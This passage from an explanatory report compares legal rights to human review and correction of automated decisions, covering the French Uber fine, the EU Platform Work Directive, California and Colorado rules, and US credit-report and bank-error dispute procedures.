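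The decision on automatic suspensions is dated 17 August 2026, about six years after the complaint and more than five years after the investigation began. The authority's findings covered 2018 to 2022, and it says Uber has since stopped the practice.

The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud and when it temporarily or permanently removed them for low ratings, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a person should have looked at the cases first. Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* explains that a later review would have to be able to change the outcome, and the authority found that Uber's could not.

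The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025, the year before the decision, so the maximum fine was roughly €1.78 billion. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, the actual fine was about 46% of that maximum, or 1.85% of turnover. The published summary does not show how the fine was split between the automated decisions and the lack of information.

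Uber calls the fine disproportionate and has appealed. It says that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never permanently removed a driver for suspected fraud without human review, and that it never automated permanent removals. It also says that it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. If only those 126 drivers were affected, the fine would exceed €6.5 million per driver.

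But the figure of 126 covers only one of the five years and leaves out every temporary suspension. The authority has not published its own count of affected drivers, so outsiders cannot tell whether Uber mistakenly suspended hundreds of honest people or tens of thousands. The claim about human review is also weaker than it sounds, because the appeal court had found no proof of meaningful review for three drivers whom Uber had removed for fraud.

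Uber has a stronger argument for short suspensions. If a driver is overcharging passengers, an immediate block protects the next passenger, and an honest driver blocked by mistake loses little if Uber lifts the block within the hour. That argument depends on how quickly Uber corrected its mistakes, because a driver suspended for a weekend can lose the money for rent. Describing suspensions as "usually brief" does not establish how quickly Uber corrected the mistaken ones.

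The courts have not yet settled the matter. Uber is also contesting the 2023 and 2024 fines, and large fines from European regulators are often reduced or overturned on appeal. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been overturned or had faced a legal challenge.

### What the drivers have received

The French drivers receive none of the fine, which goes to the Dutch state. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, told Reuters it was preparing a class action for compensation.

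By October 2023, two of the drivers who sued in Amsterdam had a claim to the €584,000. The money was a penalty for Uber's delay in explaining its decisions, not compensation for lost earnings. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* sets out a further claim for damages, on behalf of drivers in seven countries who have worked through Uber since December 2020. That claim concerns how Uber's software sets pay and allocates rides, so a win would not compensate drivers for wrongful suspensions.

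The litigation has helped later drivers more than the ones who brought it. It established that a company has to show what its reviewers do, and the practice that led to the fine has ended. But it was too slow for a driver whom Uber wrongly suspended in 2019, who needed an answer within days.

### The EU requires a human decision and a quick reply

The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers companies that organise people's work through an app or website. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Uber's automatic fraud suspensions would therefore break this rule even if they were all correct and lasted only an hour.

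The directive also addresses some weaknesses of the review in Kraków. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, and those people need the competence, training and authority to override a decision. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so, because an employee who fears for her job has a reason to agree with the software even if she has the authority to override it.

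Under Article 11, the platform must give the worker written reasons for a suspension by the day it takes effect. The worker can discuss the case with a contact person and ask for a review, and the platform must send a reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must rectify it within two weeks or, if it cannot, pay adequate compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the software or no longer using it.

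Two weeks is much faster than the GDPR requires, but it is a long time without income, and Article 11 does not restore the account in the meantime. A human decision beforehand is therefore the more important protection for a driver who relies on each week's earnings. It also protects workers who never complain. PPC Land cites Dutch survey research in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them.

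The requirement for a human decision applies whether a worker is an employee or self-employed. According to *The EU Platform Work Directive* (Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri, 2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in January 2026 that Uber drivers were independent contractors. Eurofound, an EU agency, describes the ruling more narrowly, as rejecting a trade union's claim that Uber drivers as a group were employees. On either reading, a rule limited to employees would have left many drivers unprotected. The directive also requires member states to presume that platform workers are employees unless the platform proves otherwise.

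However, Article 11 does not apply to self-employed people who count as "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms, which has its own complaints rules. Some drivers may fall into this group, and they would be entitled to a human decision but not to the two-week reply.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive places duties on governments, so drivers in a country that misses the deadline cannot rely on it directly against a private company. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies there, because an EU regulation needs no national law to take effect. The directive does not bind the UK, where many of the drivers in the Amsterdam cases worked.

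### California asks a human to corroborate

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and its main rules apply from 1 July 2027. The Act bars employers from disciplining or dismissing someone based solely on an automated system's output. If an employer relies primarily on that output, a person must corroborate the decision. According to the National Law Review, the reviewer can use either the data that the system used or other relevant information, such as evaluations, personnel files and work product.

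This check is weaker when the manager relies on the same data as the system. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a packer for slow work because its data show 40 parcels an hour against a target of 60. A manager who looks at the same data will see the same figure and can honestly corroborate the decision. To learn that the packer's conveyor belt kept breaking down, the manager would have to look elsewhere or ask. The National Law Review describes no duty to hear the employee first and no right to a second decision.

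The employer must tell employees that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a human reviewed and corroborated the result. On request, it must also describe the data that the system used. This could help the packer show that the figures were wrong or incomplete, but the employer has no deadline for correcting them, unlike a platform under the EU directive. The Act forbids retaliation against employees who use these rights.

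The new law covers fewer decisions than the bill that Newsom vetoed in October 2025. HR Dive reported that the earlier bill also dealt with hiring and promotion and would have required employers to give workers advance notice of automated systems. Newsom objected that it placed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even harmless tools. He also thought its restrictions were too broad, because they might deprive employers of a useful way to reward good workers. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Jerry McNerney, had argued that errors in such software were already causing accidental dismissals.

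SB 947 leaves enforcement mainly to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. Employees cannot sue for wages lost because of a violation, but they can sue on the state's behalf under California's Private Attorneys General Act, which provides for civil penalties of $500 per violation, court orders and legal costs. A single $500 penalty is unlikely to deter a large employer, though the penalties could add up if it dismissed thousands of people the same way. A proposed federal law would let workers claim lost wages or up to $20,000 per violation, and twice that for wilful or repeated ones, but the National Law Review considers it unlikely to advance.

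SB 947 also exempts gig workers, so it will not help Uber drivers in San Francisco, where the company is based. If Uber ends their contracts, they must instead use the appeals process required by Proposition 22, a 2020 ballot measure.

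## Colorado and California: data correction, human appeal and opt-out

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, and no general federal right to have a human review an automated decision. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights of October 2022 called for opt-outs and for "timely human consideration and remedy" when an automated system fails or someone wants to contest its effects. It set no deadline and was explicitly non-binding.

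From 1 January 2027, a Colorado statute and a set of California regulations will apply parts of this idea to software that helps decide on loans, housing, education, jobs and some health care. Colorado will let people who are refused correct their data and ask for a human review. In California, a business will usually be able to choose whether to let people opt out of the software or appeal to a human.

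### Colorado replaces its first law before it applies

Colorado's first AI Act, passed in May 2024, required companies to assess the impact of "high-risk" AI systems and take reasonable care that they did not discriminate. It also let people correct wrong data and appeal to a human where this was "technically feasible". The state postponed the Act to June 2026 and then replaced it. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026).

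Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, keeps people's rights after a refusal but drops most of the duties that applied beforehand. Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* describes this as a shift from broad governance and impact assessments to notices, explanations, correction and human review. The change matters for correcting systemic errors because an impact assessment can expose a faulty rule that harms thousands of people who never complain, whereas a reviewer sees only contested cases.

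Colorado's law applies when software "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) stresses that the law can apply even when a human makes the final decision. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives the example of a manager who interviews mainly the applicants whom an AI tool ranked highest. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company could argue that the manager had made the decision, but in Colorado the rejected applicants would probably still have rights.

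The law also excludes fraud prevention and controls on money laundering, so it would not help Ruth Adeyemi with her frozen account. Most health care providers are exempt, and insurers that follow the state's separate insurance rules count as compliant. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law, which the attorney general heads, believes the law does not bind state and local governments. That reading would leave out many decisions about public benefits, even though the statute lists them.

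### What a refused person can ask for

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a company to tell people about the software before using it, though a prominent public notice is enough. If a decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. It must also explain how to find out which data it used and where they came from, and how to correct the data or ask for a review.

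The correction right covers facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. Suppose a lender's software gives an applicant a low score because the file shows a missed payment that never happened. The lender must remove the missed payment, but the applicant cannot demand a particular score. The applicant can seek a new decision under a separate right to "meaningful human review and reconsideration", which the lender must provide only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

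Under the statute, the human reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, consider the relevant evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and not default to that output. These requirements resemble the European regulators' test, but they don't specify how much time the reviewer should have.

### What "commercially reasonable" leaves open

The statute does not define when a human review is commercially reasonable. The 2024 wording made exceptions where human review was technically infeasible, which is rare, or where an appeal was not in the person's best interest, for instance because a delay might endanger their life. The new wording lets a company argue that a review would cost too much.

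The cost of human review depends on how many people ask for it. Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 applications a year and a proper review takes half an hour. If 1% of the refused applicants ask for one, the lender needs 500 hours of work, less than a third of one employee's year. If 20% ask, it needs 10,000 hours, or about six employees. A lender might call the first workload reasonable and the second unreasonable, in which case the right would weaken as more people used it.

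The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the draft that the department published in August, listed seven factors to weigh:

- the type of review
- the size of the harm
- whether the harm can be reversed
- the value of looking at the evidence
- the company's size and capacity
- the marginal cost and technical feasibility of the review
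- the availability of qualified reviewers

Marginal cost is the cost of one more review, which stays about the same however many people complain. But a shortage of reviewers gets worse as complaints rise, so the list does not fully settle the lender's argument.

The draft presumed a review was reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need. Its example was a tenant who lost a lease because software counted rule violations that an investigation had cleared the tenant of. The landlord could avoid a review only by proving that it was impossible or could not change the result.

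The department adopted the final rules on 19 November. The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules again list factors, including harm to the consumer, cost, feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that declines a review must support its refusal with specific evidence. This protects applicants, who cannot know what a review would cost the company. But the company still makes the first judgment about its own costs, and the applicant can't sue over that judgment.

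The August draft also gave a company 10 days to acknowledge a request for review and 45 days to finish the review, and the reviewer had to give reasons specific to the person's evidence. Where possible, the company had to suspend the decision in the meantime. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), the October revision kept a pause while the company corrected data. Such a pause helps someone who is about to lose a lease or an existing subsidy, but it does little for someone refused a new loan, since suspending the refusal doesn't pay out the money.

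Under the August timetable, an applicant could wait 30 days for the explanation and another 45 for the review, or 75 days in all. The draft also barred automated decision software from assisting in the review. That rule guards against automation bias, but it might also stop a reviewer from using a program that could shorten the wait by matching an invoice to a payment.

### A court order holds back enforcement

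The law takes effect on 1 January, but the attorney general cannot enforce it yet. xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, sued over the 2024 Act on 9 April 2026, and the US Justice Department intervened weeks later, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. xAI and the attorney general then jointly asked the court to pause the case, and the court paused it on 27 April. The new law has since made many of xAI's original claims moot.

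According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to ask for an injunction and amend its complaint. Counting from 19 November, the deadline is 17 December. The attorney general may not enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion, though the law firm notes that xAI may decide not to file one.

This delay matters more in Colorado than in many places, because affected people cannot sue under SB 26-189 and only the attorney general can enforce it. Someone refused a loan in January may therefore ask for a review but have no way to compel one. State anti-discrimination law still applies, but it does not help someone with an ordinary data error.

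Even after the court rules, enforcement may be light. Until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of a full-time post.

### California lets the business choose

California's privacy agency issued the state's regulations to implement the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). They apply to fewer organisations than Colorado's law, which has no size threshold and includes non-profits. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that, to be covered, a business must have annual revenue of at least about $28 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information.

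The regulations also cover fewer decisions, because they apply only when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside them if it has "human involvement", which requires a person who knows how to interpret and use the software's output, analyses that output together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. An employee who sees only a score and a "confirm" button fails at least the second requirement. A loan officer who reads the whole file and sometimes disagrees with the software meets all three requirements, so the applicant has no rights under these regulations.

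If the regulations do apply, the business must give notice, by the time it collects the information it will process, of how the software works, how to opt out, and how it will decide about people who do. Afterwards, people can ask what the software was for, how it processed their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output.

The opt-out is the regulations' main remedy, but a business can refuse it by offering a qualifying human appeal. In such an appeal, a person can challenge the decision and send information to a reviewer who has the authority to overturn it. Other exceptions include one for tools used in hiring or admission decisions only to assess a candidate's ability to perform, provided that the tools work and do not unlawfully discriminate.

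Most large businesses will probably prefer the appeal because it should need fewer staff. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan and the software would refuse 3,000 of them. If 5% of applicants opt out, employees must decide 500 applications, many of which the software would have approved. If 5% of the refused applicants appeal, employees must review 150. The appeal is also more useful to most applicants, because few people think about a lender's software before it refuses them. The exception mainly hurts those who know their case is unusual and want a person to look at it from the start.

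### One loan refusal in two states

In a hypothetical case, Marcus Bell, a self-employed electrician, applies to a large online lender for a $9,000 loan, and its software rejects his application in seconds without any employee seeing it.

In Colorado he learns within 30 days that the lender refused him because his income was too low. Federal law already requires lenders to explain refusals, and Colorado accepts the same letter if it also contains the information the state requires. He asks for his data and finds that the software read only one of his two bank accounts, so it recorded a monthly income of $2,100 instead of $4,100. He sends the missing statements and the lender corrects the file. Under the August draft, the lender would then have to repeat the decision with the right figure and tell him the result, though a program could do all of this.

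Suppose the applicant's income figure was right, but low because he spent the spring recovering from surgery. He has since signed a year-long contract with a builder. He has nothing to correct, so he needs a person to read the contract. A lender with a staff of underwriters would struggle to show that human review was commercially unreasonable, though a lender with three employees might succeed. Refusing a personal loan is unlikely to count as denying a basic need, so he probably could not rely on the presumption in the draft.

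Human review may also not help Marcus. If the lender rejects everyone with a credit score below 620 and his is correctly recorded as 611, the reviewer could check that the software worked properly and stop there, without having to ask whether the cut-off made sense for him. The August draft approved this kind of review in its example of a shopper whom a store refused a credit card.

In California, Marcus's rights depend on what the loan is for. The CCPA exempts personal information that financial companies handle under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal privacy law that protects people who use financial services for household purposes. If he wants the $9,000 for a new kitchen, the state's rules therefore give him no right to a correction or an appeal, even though they list lending as a covered field. He still gets the federal letter, and he can dispute errors in his credit report under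 a separate federal law.

Colorado's legislature avoided much of this problem. *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026) notes that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley exception in the state's general privacy law does not apply to the new correction right. For similar reasons, *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) expects the Colorado rules to drive AI policy more generally.

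If Marcus wants the money for a work van, the federal exemption should not apply, so California's rules can apply. He can correct the income figure under the CCPA's general correction right, but the regulations on automated decisions don't mention correction or require the lender to decide again. For the surgery, he can appeal to a human if the lender chose to offer appeals. If it offered an opt-out instead, he had to use it when he applied.

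| What went wrong | Colorado | California, household loan | California, business loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong income on file | Corrected record, and a new decision if commercially reasonable | Neither | Corrected record; a human if the lender offers appeals |
| Correct file, missing fact | A human, if commercially reasonable | Neither | A human if the lender offers appeals, or if he opted out in time |
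| Correct file, and a loan officer who properly weighed it refused him | A human, if commercially reasonable and the software influenced the refusal | Neither | Neither |

### Arguments over cost and loopholes

Businesses wanted Colorado to require less and give them more time to comply. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups complained in October about the short timetable and conflicts with existing laws. AFSA (2026), a lenders' trade association, argued that the law barely reaches insurance and health care, and called health care a trivial part of its scope.

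In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least a year between the final rules and the first duties. The October draft presumed that software had influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and the outcome matched. Crenshaw objected that the presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer independently reached the same conclusion, which removes a reason to employ such reviewers. This is a fair point about incentives, since a careful loan officer helps every applicant. However, the draft let companies rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review. Without the presumption, a company could easily say that its employee had agreed with the software by coincidence.

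Crenshaw is less convincing on human review. The letter says the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. But the statute also requires the reviewer to consider the evidence and not default to the software's output, and much of the rule elaborates on those two conditions.

Neither side has a good estimate of what the reviews will cost in Colorado. Crenshaw complained that the department had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. State law let anyone request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of the proposal's publication, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. In California, the privacy agency estimated in 2024 that an early version of its rules would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. That figure is a poor guide to the cost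 of a human appeal because it also covered cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, and the agency narrowed the rules before adopting them.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay asked Colorado for stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the October hearing. In California, consumer and labour groups had opposed the narrowing of the rules in 2025. An earlier draft also covered software that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, but the agency removed those words. A lender whose officers follow the software's advice in 95 of 100 cases can therefore stay outside the regulations, as long as the officers actually analyse each file.

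## Credit reports and bank errors: correction against a deadline

Colorado's right to correct a lender's data is new, but Americans have been able to dispute their credit records since Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970. Credit agencies collect records of people's debts and payments and sell them as reports to lenders, landlords and employers. The three largest, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, hold files on most American adults. At first, agencies only had to investigate a dispute "within a reasonable period of time", but a 1996 amendment set a limit of 30 days. The Act requires a reasonable investigation by that deadline but does not require a human to carry it out.

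A second federal law sets deadlines for investigating errors in electronic payments. It also requires a bank that needs longer than the first deadline to provisionally return the disputed money while it keeps investigating.

### How a credit dispute runs

Suppose Marcus Bell, the electrician from the Colorado example, once owed $1,000 on a credit card. The card company agreed in writing to accept $600 as full settlement, and he paid it. His credit report still shows $400 unpaid.

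Marcus can dispute the entry with the credit agency free of charge. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, the agency then has five business days to notify the company that supplied the entry (the "furnisher"), and must pass on all the relevant information he sent. The agency must also consider that information. It has 30 days to finish its investigation, or up to 45 if he sends new relevant information in that time.

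The agency must correct or delete the entry if it proves wrong or incomplete, or if nobody can verify it. So if the card company has lost its records or never replies, the entry has to come off Marcus's report. Under the European right to human intervention, if an organisation doesn't reply, the decision stands and the person has to complain to a regulator or sue.

The agency must send Marcus the result in writing within five business days of finishing its investigation, with a copy of his revised report. If he asks, it must also describe how it checked the entry and whom it contacted. He can ask it to notify any lender that received the old report in the past six months, or any employer that received it in the past two years. Those lenders don't have to reconsider their refusals, so he would probably have to apply again.

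If the entry stays, Marcus can add a statement of his side. The agency may limit the statement to 100 words if it helps him write it. Later reports must include the statement or a summary. Such statements were more useful when a loan officer read the whole file, since credit-scoring software generally ignores them.

The Act also has some shortcuts. An agency that deletes an entry within three business days can tell the person by phone and skip most of the other steps. It can drop a dispute that it reasonably considers frivolous, but must give its reasons within five business days. An agency must delete a veteran's medical debt if it receives proof that the Department of Veterans Affairs is responsible for the bill. A program could safely handle these deletions, because the document settles the question.

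### How e-OSCAR turns a dispute into codes

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, sued Experian on 7 January 2025. Its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025) describes in detail how Experian handles disputes and alleges that the company typically processes more than a million a month. At ten minutes each, a million disputes would take about 167,000 hours, or a month of full-time work for more than a thousand people.

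Agencies and furnishers save much of this time by exchanging a one-page form on e-OSCAR, a web platform. The form identifies the person, shows the account as the agency reports it, and gives the reason for the dispute as a three-digit code, sometimes with a short description or attached documents. The furnisher replies with a two-digit code meaning that the entry is accurate or that the agency should change or delete it. The two sides usually have no other contact about the case.

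The fact that Marcus settled his debt could easily get lost in this exchange. The CFPB alleges that Experian's website told people to choose "Account paid in full" even if they had paid under a settlement, and that Experian then sent the furnisher a code for a dispute about the account's status, although e-OSCAR has a separate code for settled accounts. A clerk at the card company might look up the account, see that Marcus had paid $600 of $1,000, and confirm the remaining $400. The settlement letter would prevent this mistake, but the CFPB says Experian's staff sometimes failed to attach such documents.

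Experian also allegedly accepted answers that could not be true. Some furnishers reported an overdue balance larger than the total debt, or a first missed payment a month after the customer had paid off the loan. Ordinary software can catch contradictions like these. According to the CFPB, Experian sometimes used preset rules to alter such answers to make them look consistent, without asking the furnisher what had happened.

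Human review did not always fix errors either. In 2020, furnishers tried to remove people whom Experian had wrongly listed as joint users of an account, but Experian's software rejected some of the corrections. Employees then reviewed those cases manually and also left the errors in place. The CFPB counts more than 1,700 affected files.

A debt can return to a credit report after an agency has deleted it. Suppose the card company sells Marcus's supposed $400 debt to a collection firm, which reports it under its own name. The CFPB says Experian checked only whether the company that first reported a deleted debt had reported it again, and did not compare details such as the balance or the original creditor's name. Marcus would have to start a new dispute over a debt he had already disproved.

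### The suit against Experian

The CFPB called Experian's investigations a sham. It also alleged that Experian had forwarded more than two million disputes late between January 2018 and October 2021, and that its letters often failed to explain the result. In one version, Experian told people that their entry "was either updated or deleted". Experian (2025) replied that the suit was "completely without merit" and that the company investigated every dispute thoroughly. Hill (2025) reported in *Experian Says CFPB Suit Is Too Late, Too Flawed To Proceed* that Experian called the case an "attempt to legislate through enforcement" in court.

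Experian's best argument is that the furnisher holds the account records and is normally the right party to ask. Some appeals courts have accepted this where an agency had no reason to doubt the furnisher. But in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California wrote that relying only on the e-OSCAR form does not in itself prove a reasonable investigation. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the agency had reason to doubt the furnisher, such as a settlement letter or an impossible date.

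The judge also held that the CFPB, unlike individuals who sue, can enforce the required procedure without proving that particular entries were wrong. But she dismissed two claims that Experian's coding and its reliance on furnishers were unfair practices, because the CFPB had not shown that they were likely to leave reports inaccurate. The CFPB could try again, and its later complaint revived the claim about relying on furnishers.

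The case also continued after a change of government. In February 2025, under a new acting director, the CFPB asked for a pause, and Experian did not object. The court refused, according to Orrick's *District court denies CFPB’s motion to stay dispute against CRA* (2025). Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) reports that the CFPB kept this case but dropped six others it had brought under the same Act between 2021 and 2024.

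No judgment or settlement has followed. *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, the CFPB's record of the case, lists several rounds of argument over whether the CFPB sued too late. The court let the suit proceed in October 2025. The last dated event is a January 2026 ruling on Experian's defences, with the two sides still gathering evidence. The Act gives Experian 30 days to answer Marcus, and the suit over whether its answers are good enough has been in court for almost two years.

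Individuals can also sue, and sometimes win. In July 2026 a Texas jury awarded $95,000 to Ronald Garcia Delgado, whose credit file Experian had mixed with his son's, according to his lawyers at Consumer Justice Law Firm (2026). Lenders had refused him credit several times. Experian's software had matched the two men by first name and address, although they were born 24 years apart. The other two large credit agencies had not made the mistake.

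### How many reports are wrong

In December 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which then oversaw credit agencies, reported to Congress on a study of errors in credit reports. Its researchers recruited 1,001 people whose credit scores roughly matched the national distribution. A trained assistant reviewed each person's reports with them, 2,968 in all. People who found an error that might affect their score then filed disputes in the ordinary way. Fair Isaac, which produces the FICO credit score, rescored the corrected reports.

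| Result | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed a potentially important error | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed | 206 | 21% |
| Had a score change on at least one report | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better credit-risk tier | about 52 | 5% |

About 79% of those who filed disputes had a report changed, a very high overturn rate. Some of those changes may have removed accurate entries, because an agency must also delete what it cannot verify. But some of the disputes the agencies rejected probably concerned real errors. In a 2015 follow-up, the FTC contacted 121 participants whose disputes remained at least partly unresolved. Of these, 37 had come to accept that the reports were right. The other 84 still thought something was wrong, and half of them planned to give up.

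The study shows what a correction right can do when each person has help looking for errors. Few people have that help, and those who never check their reports will not dispute any errors. If the 5% figure held for the roughly 200 million Americans with credit files, errors might have raised loan costs for about ten million people. The figure is 14 years old, and the agencies have since changed some of their procedures.

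Newer figures are mostly for complaints to the regulator, not disputes filed with an agency. Between January 2024 and June 2025 the CFPB received almost 4.8 million complaints about credit and consumer reporting, according to its *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025). About 3.9 million of them concerned the three largest agencies, and complaints about those agencies had grown by almost 3,000% since January 2020. About half of the complaints sent on to the three agencies came from people who said they had already tried to get an inaccuracy fixed. By mid-2025 each of the three was taking more than 50 days on average to answer a complaint.

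Consumers' complaints succeeded less often after the government weakened the regulator. A ProPublica analysis, republished by Daily Kos as *Credit bureaus are leaving more mistakes on frustrated consumers’ reports*, found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025. The agencies say many complaints are illegitimate and come from credit-repair firms, which charge people to challenge bad entries.

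That explanation may account for a low rate, but it does not easily explain such a sudden fall. Equifax also gets bulk complaints, and its rate did not drop in the same way. It had signed a consent order with the CFPB in January 2025, promising to change how it handles disputes and accepting continued oversight. The comparison suggests that the threat of enforcement matters at least as much as the quality of the complaints.

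ProPublica interviewed Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant whose credit score fell by about 85 points because of a $240,000 student loan. Sheppard sent the agencies documents showing that the loan belonged to an ex-husband, and the loan's account manager confirmed it. Nearly a year later the debt was still on the report, threatening Sheppard's plan to buy a more accessible home to share with a disabled father. Outsiders will find fewer such cases because the CFPB said in August 2026 that it would stop publishing consumers' own accounts of their complaints, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*.

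### An error no single dispute could reach

From 17 March to 6 April 2022, a coding error at Equifax changed some of the credit scores the company sent to lenders. About four million people applied for credit in that period, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors*, though Equifax has said fewer than 300,000 scores moved by 25 points or more.

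The right to dispute was almost useless here because it covers items in a person's file, and Equifax said the files were unchanged. Under the European court's SCHUFA judgment, the score itself can count as a decision that people may contest, but few would have known they had a reason to.

A correction for everyone affected therefore came through a class action. In August 2026 a judge gave preliminary approval to a $100 million settlement, in which Equifax admits no wrongdoing. Split equally among four million people, that would be $25 each before legal costs, though claimants will get more if many people don't claim. Even if the court gives final approval in January 2027, the money will arrive almost five years after the error, too late for someone who has been paying a higher mortgage rate since then.

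### Returning the money while the bank investigates

Congress directly addressed the wait for corrections to electronic payments in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. The Act and its rules, known as Regulation E, cover errors such as unauthorised payments and payments of the wrong amount. The customer must report an error within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that first shows it.

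Suppose a company Marcus has never heard of takes $400 from his bank account by direct debit, and he reports it on Monday 1 March 2027. The bank has ten business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days from his report only if it puts the $400 back by the tenth business day and lets him spend it, which is called provisional credit. The table compares his position with that of someone who disputes a false $400 debt on a credit report the same day.

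| Date | $400 taken from a bank account | False $400 debt on a credit report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | He reports the payment and is $400 short | He disputes the entry, and lenders can still see it |
| 5 March | Still $400 short | The agency must have told the furnisher |
| 15 March | The bank must have decided or returned the money provisionally | Lenders can still see the entry |
| 30 March | He can spend the money | The agency must have confirmed, corrected or deleted the entry |
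| 15 April | The bank must have decided | An extended investigation must have ended the day before |

Marcus bears the loss for the first two weeks, and then his bank does. Payment-network rules usually let his bank send an unauthorised debit back to the company's bank, so his bank may soon recover the money. If it finds that an error occurred, it must correct the error within one business day, here by making the credit final.

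If the bank decides that Marcus did authorise the payment, it can take the $400 back. It must explain its decision in writing, and he can ask for the documents it relied on. For five business days after telling him it has taken the money back, it must also honour his cheques and regular payments without overdraft charges, so that the reversal does not make his rent payment bounce.

The person with the false debt on his report has no such protection. He may lose a lease on 20 March because of the entry, and deleting it ten days later won't get him the flat. Lawmakers could offer similar protection by having agencies hide a disputed entry until they had checked it. But someone with many genuine debts could then dispute them all and borrow while his report looked clean, before the entries returned. A bank can take back money it has credited more easily than an agency can undo a loan that another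 company has already made.

Regulation E also has limits. The investigation can last 90 days if Marcus paid with a debit card in a shop, and the bank has 20 business days to give provisional credit if the account is new. If he reports the error by phone, the bank can ask for written confirmation and withhold the credit if his letter doesn't arrive within ten business days. The rules generally don't cover a payment he made because a fraudster tricked him. They also wouldn't help an American customer in Ruth Adeyemi's position, because freezing an account is not a payment error.

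### What each right costs and invites

The duty to delete unverified entries protects people from furnishers who can't prove their claims, but credit-repair firms can exploit it. A firm may dispute every bad entry on a client's report, true or false, in the hope that some furnishers will miss the deadline. If each accurate entry had a 4% chance of going unverified in each round of disputes, five rounds would remove about 18 in every hundred. A furnisher can have an accurate entry restored by certifying it, and agencies can reject repeated disputes as frivolous. Even so, lenders lose some true information and may charge everyone a little more to cover the risk.

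Filters against bulk disputes can also catch honest people, because someone who copies a template letter from an advice website may look much like a credit-repair firm's client. The CFPB does not send complaints on to companies when it suspects that a third party is hiding its involvement, and it says that language models and AI agents have added to the strain. An AI agent can write a different, plausible letter for every entry, so the wording no longer reveals a bulk dispute.

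The same technology could make better investigations affordable, for instance by checking with the card company whether Marcus's settlement letter is genuine. Agencies would have more reason to pay for such checks if careless investigations cost them more. Lawsuits already create some of that pressure. Consumer protection suits in US federal courts reached a ten-year high in 2025, partly because of credit reporting disputes, according to Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High*.

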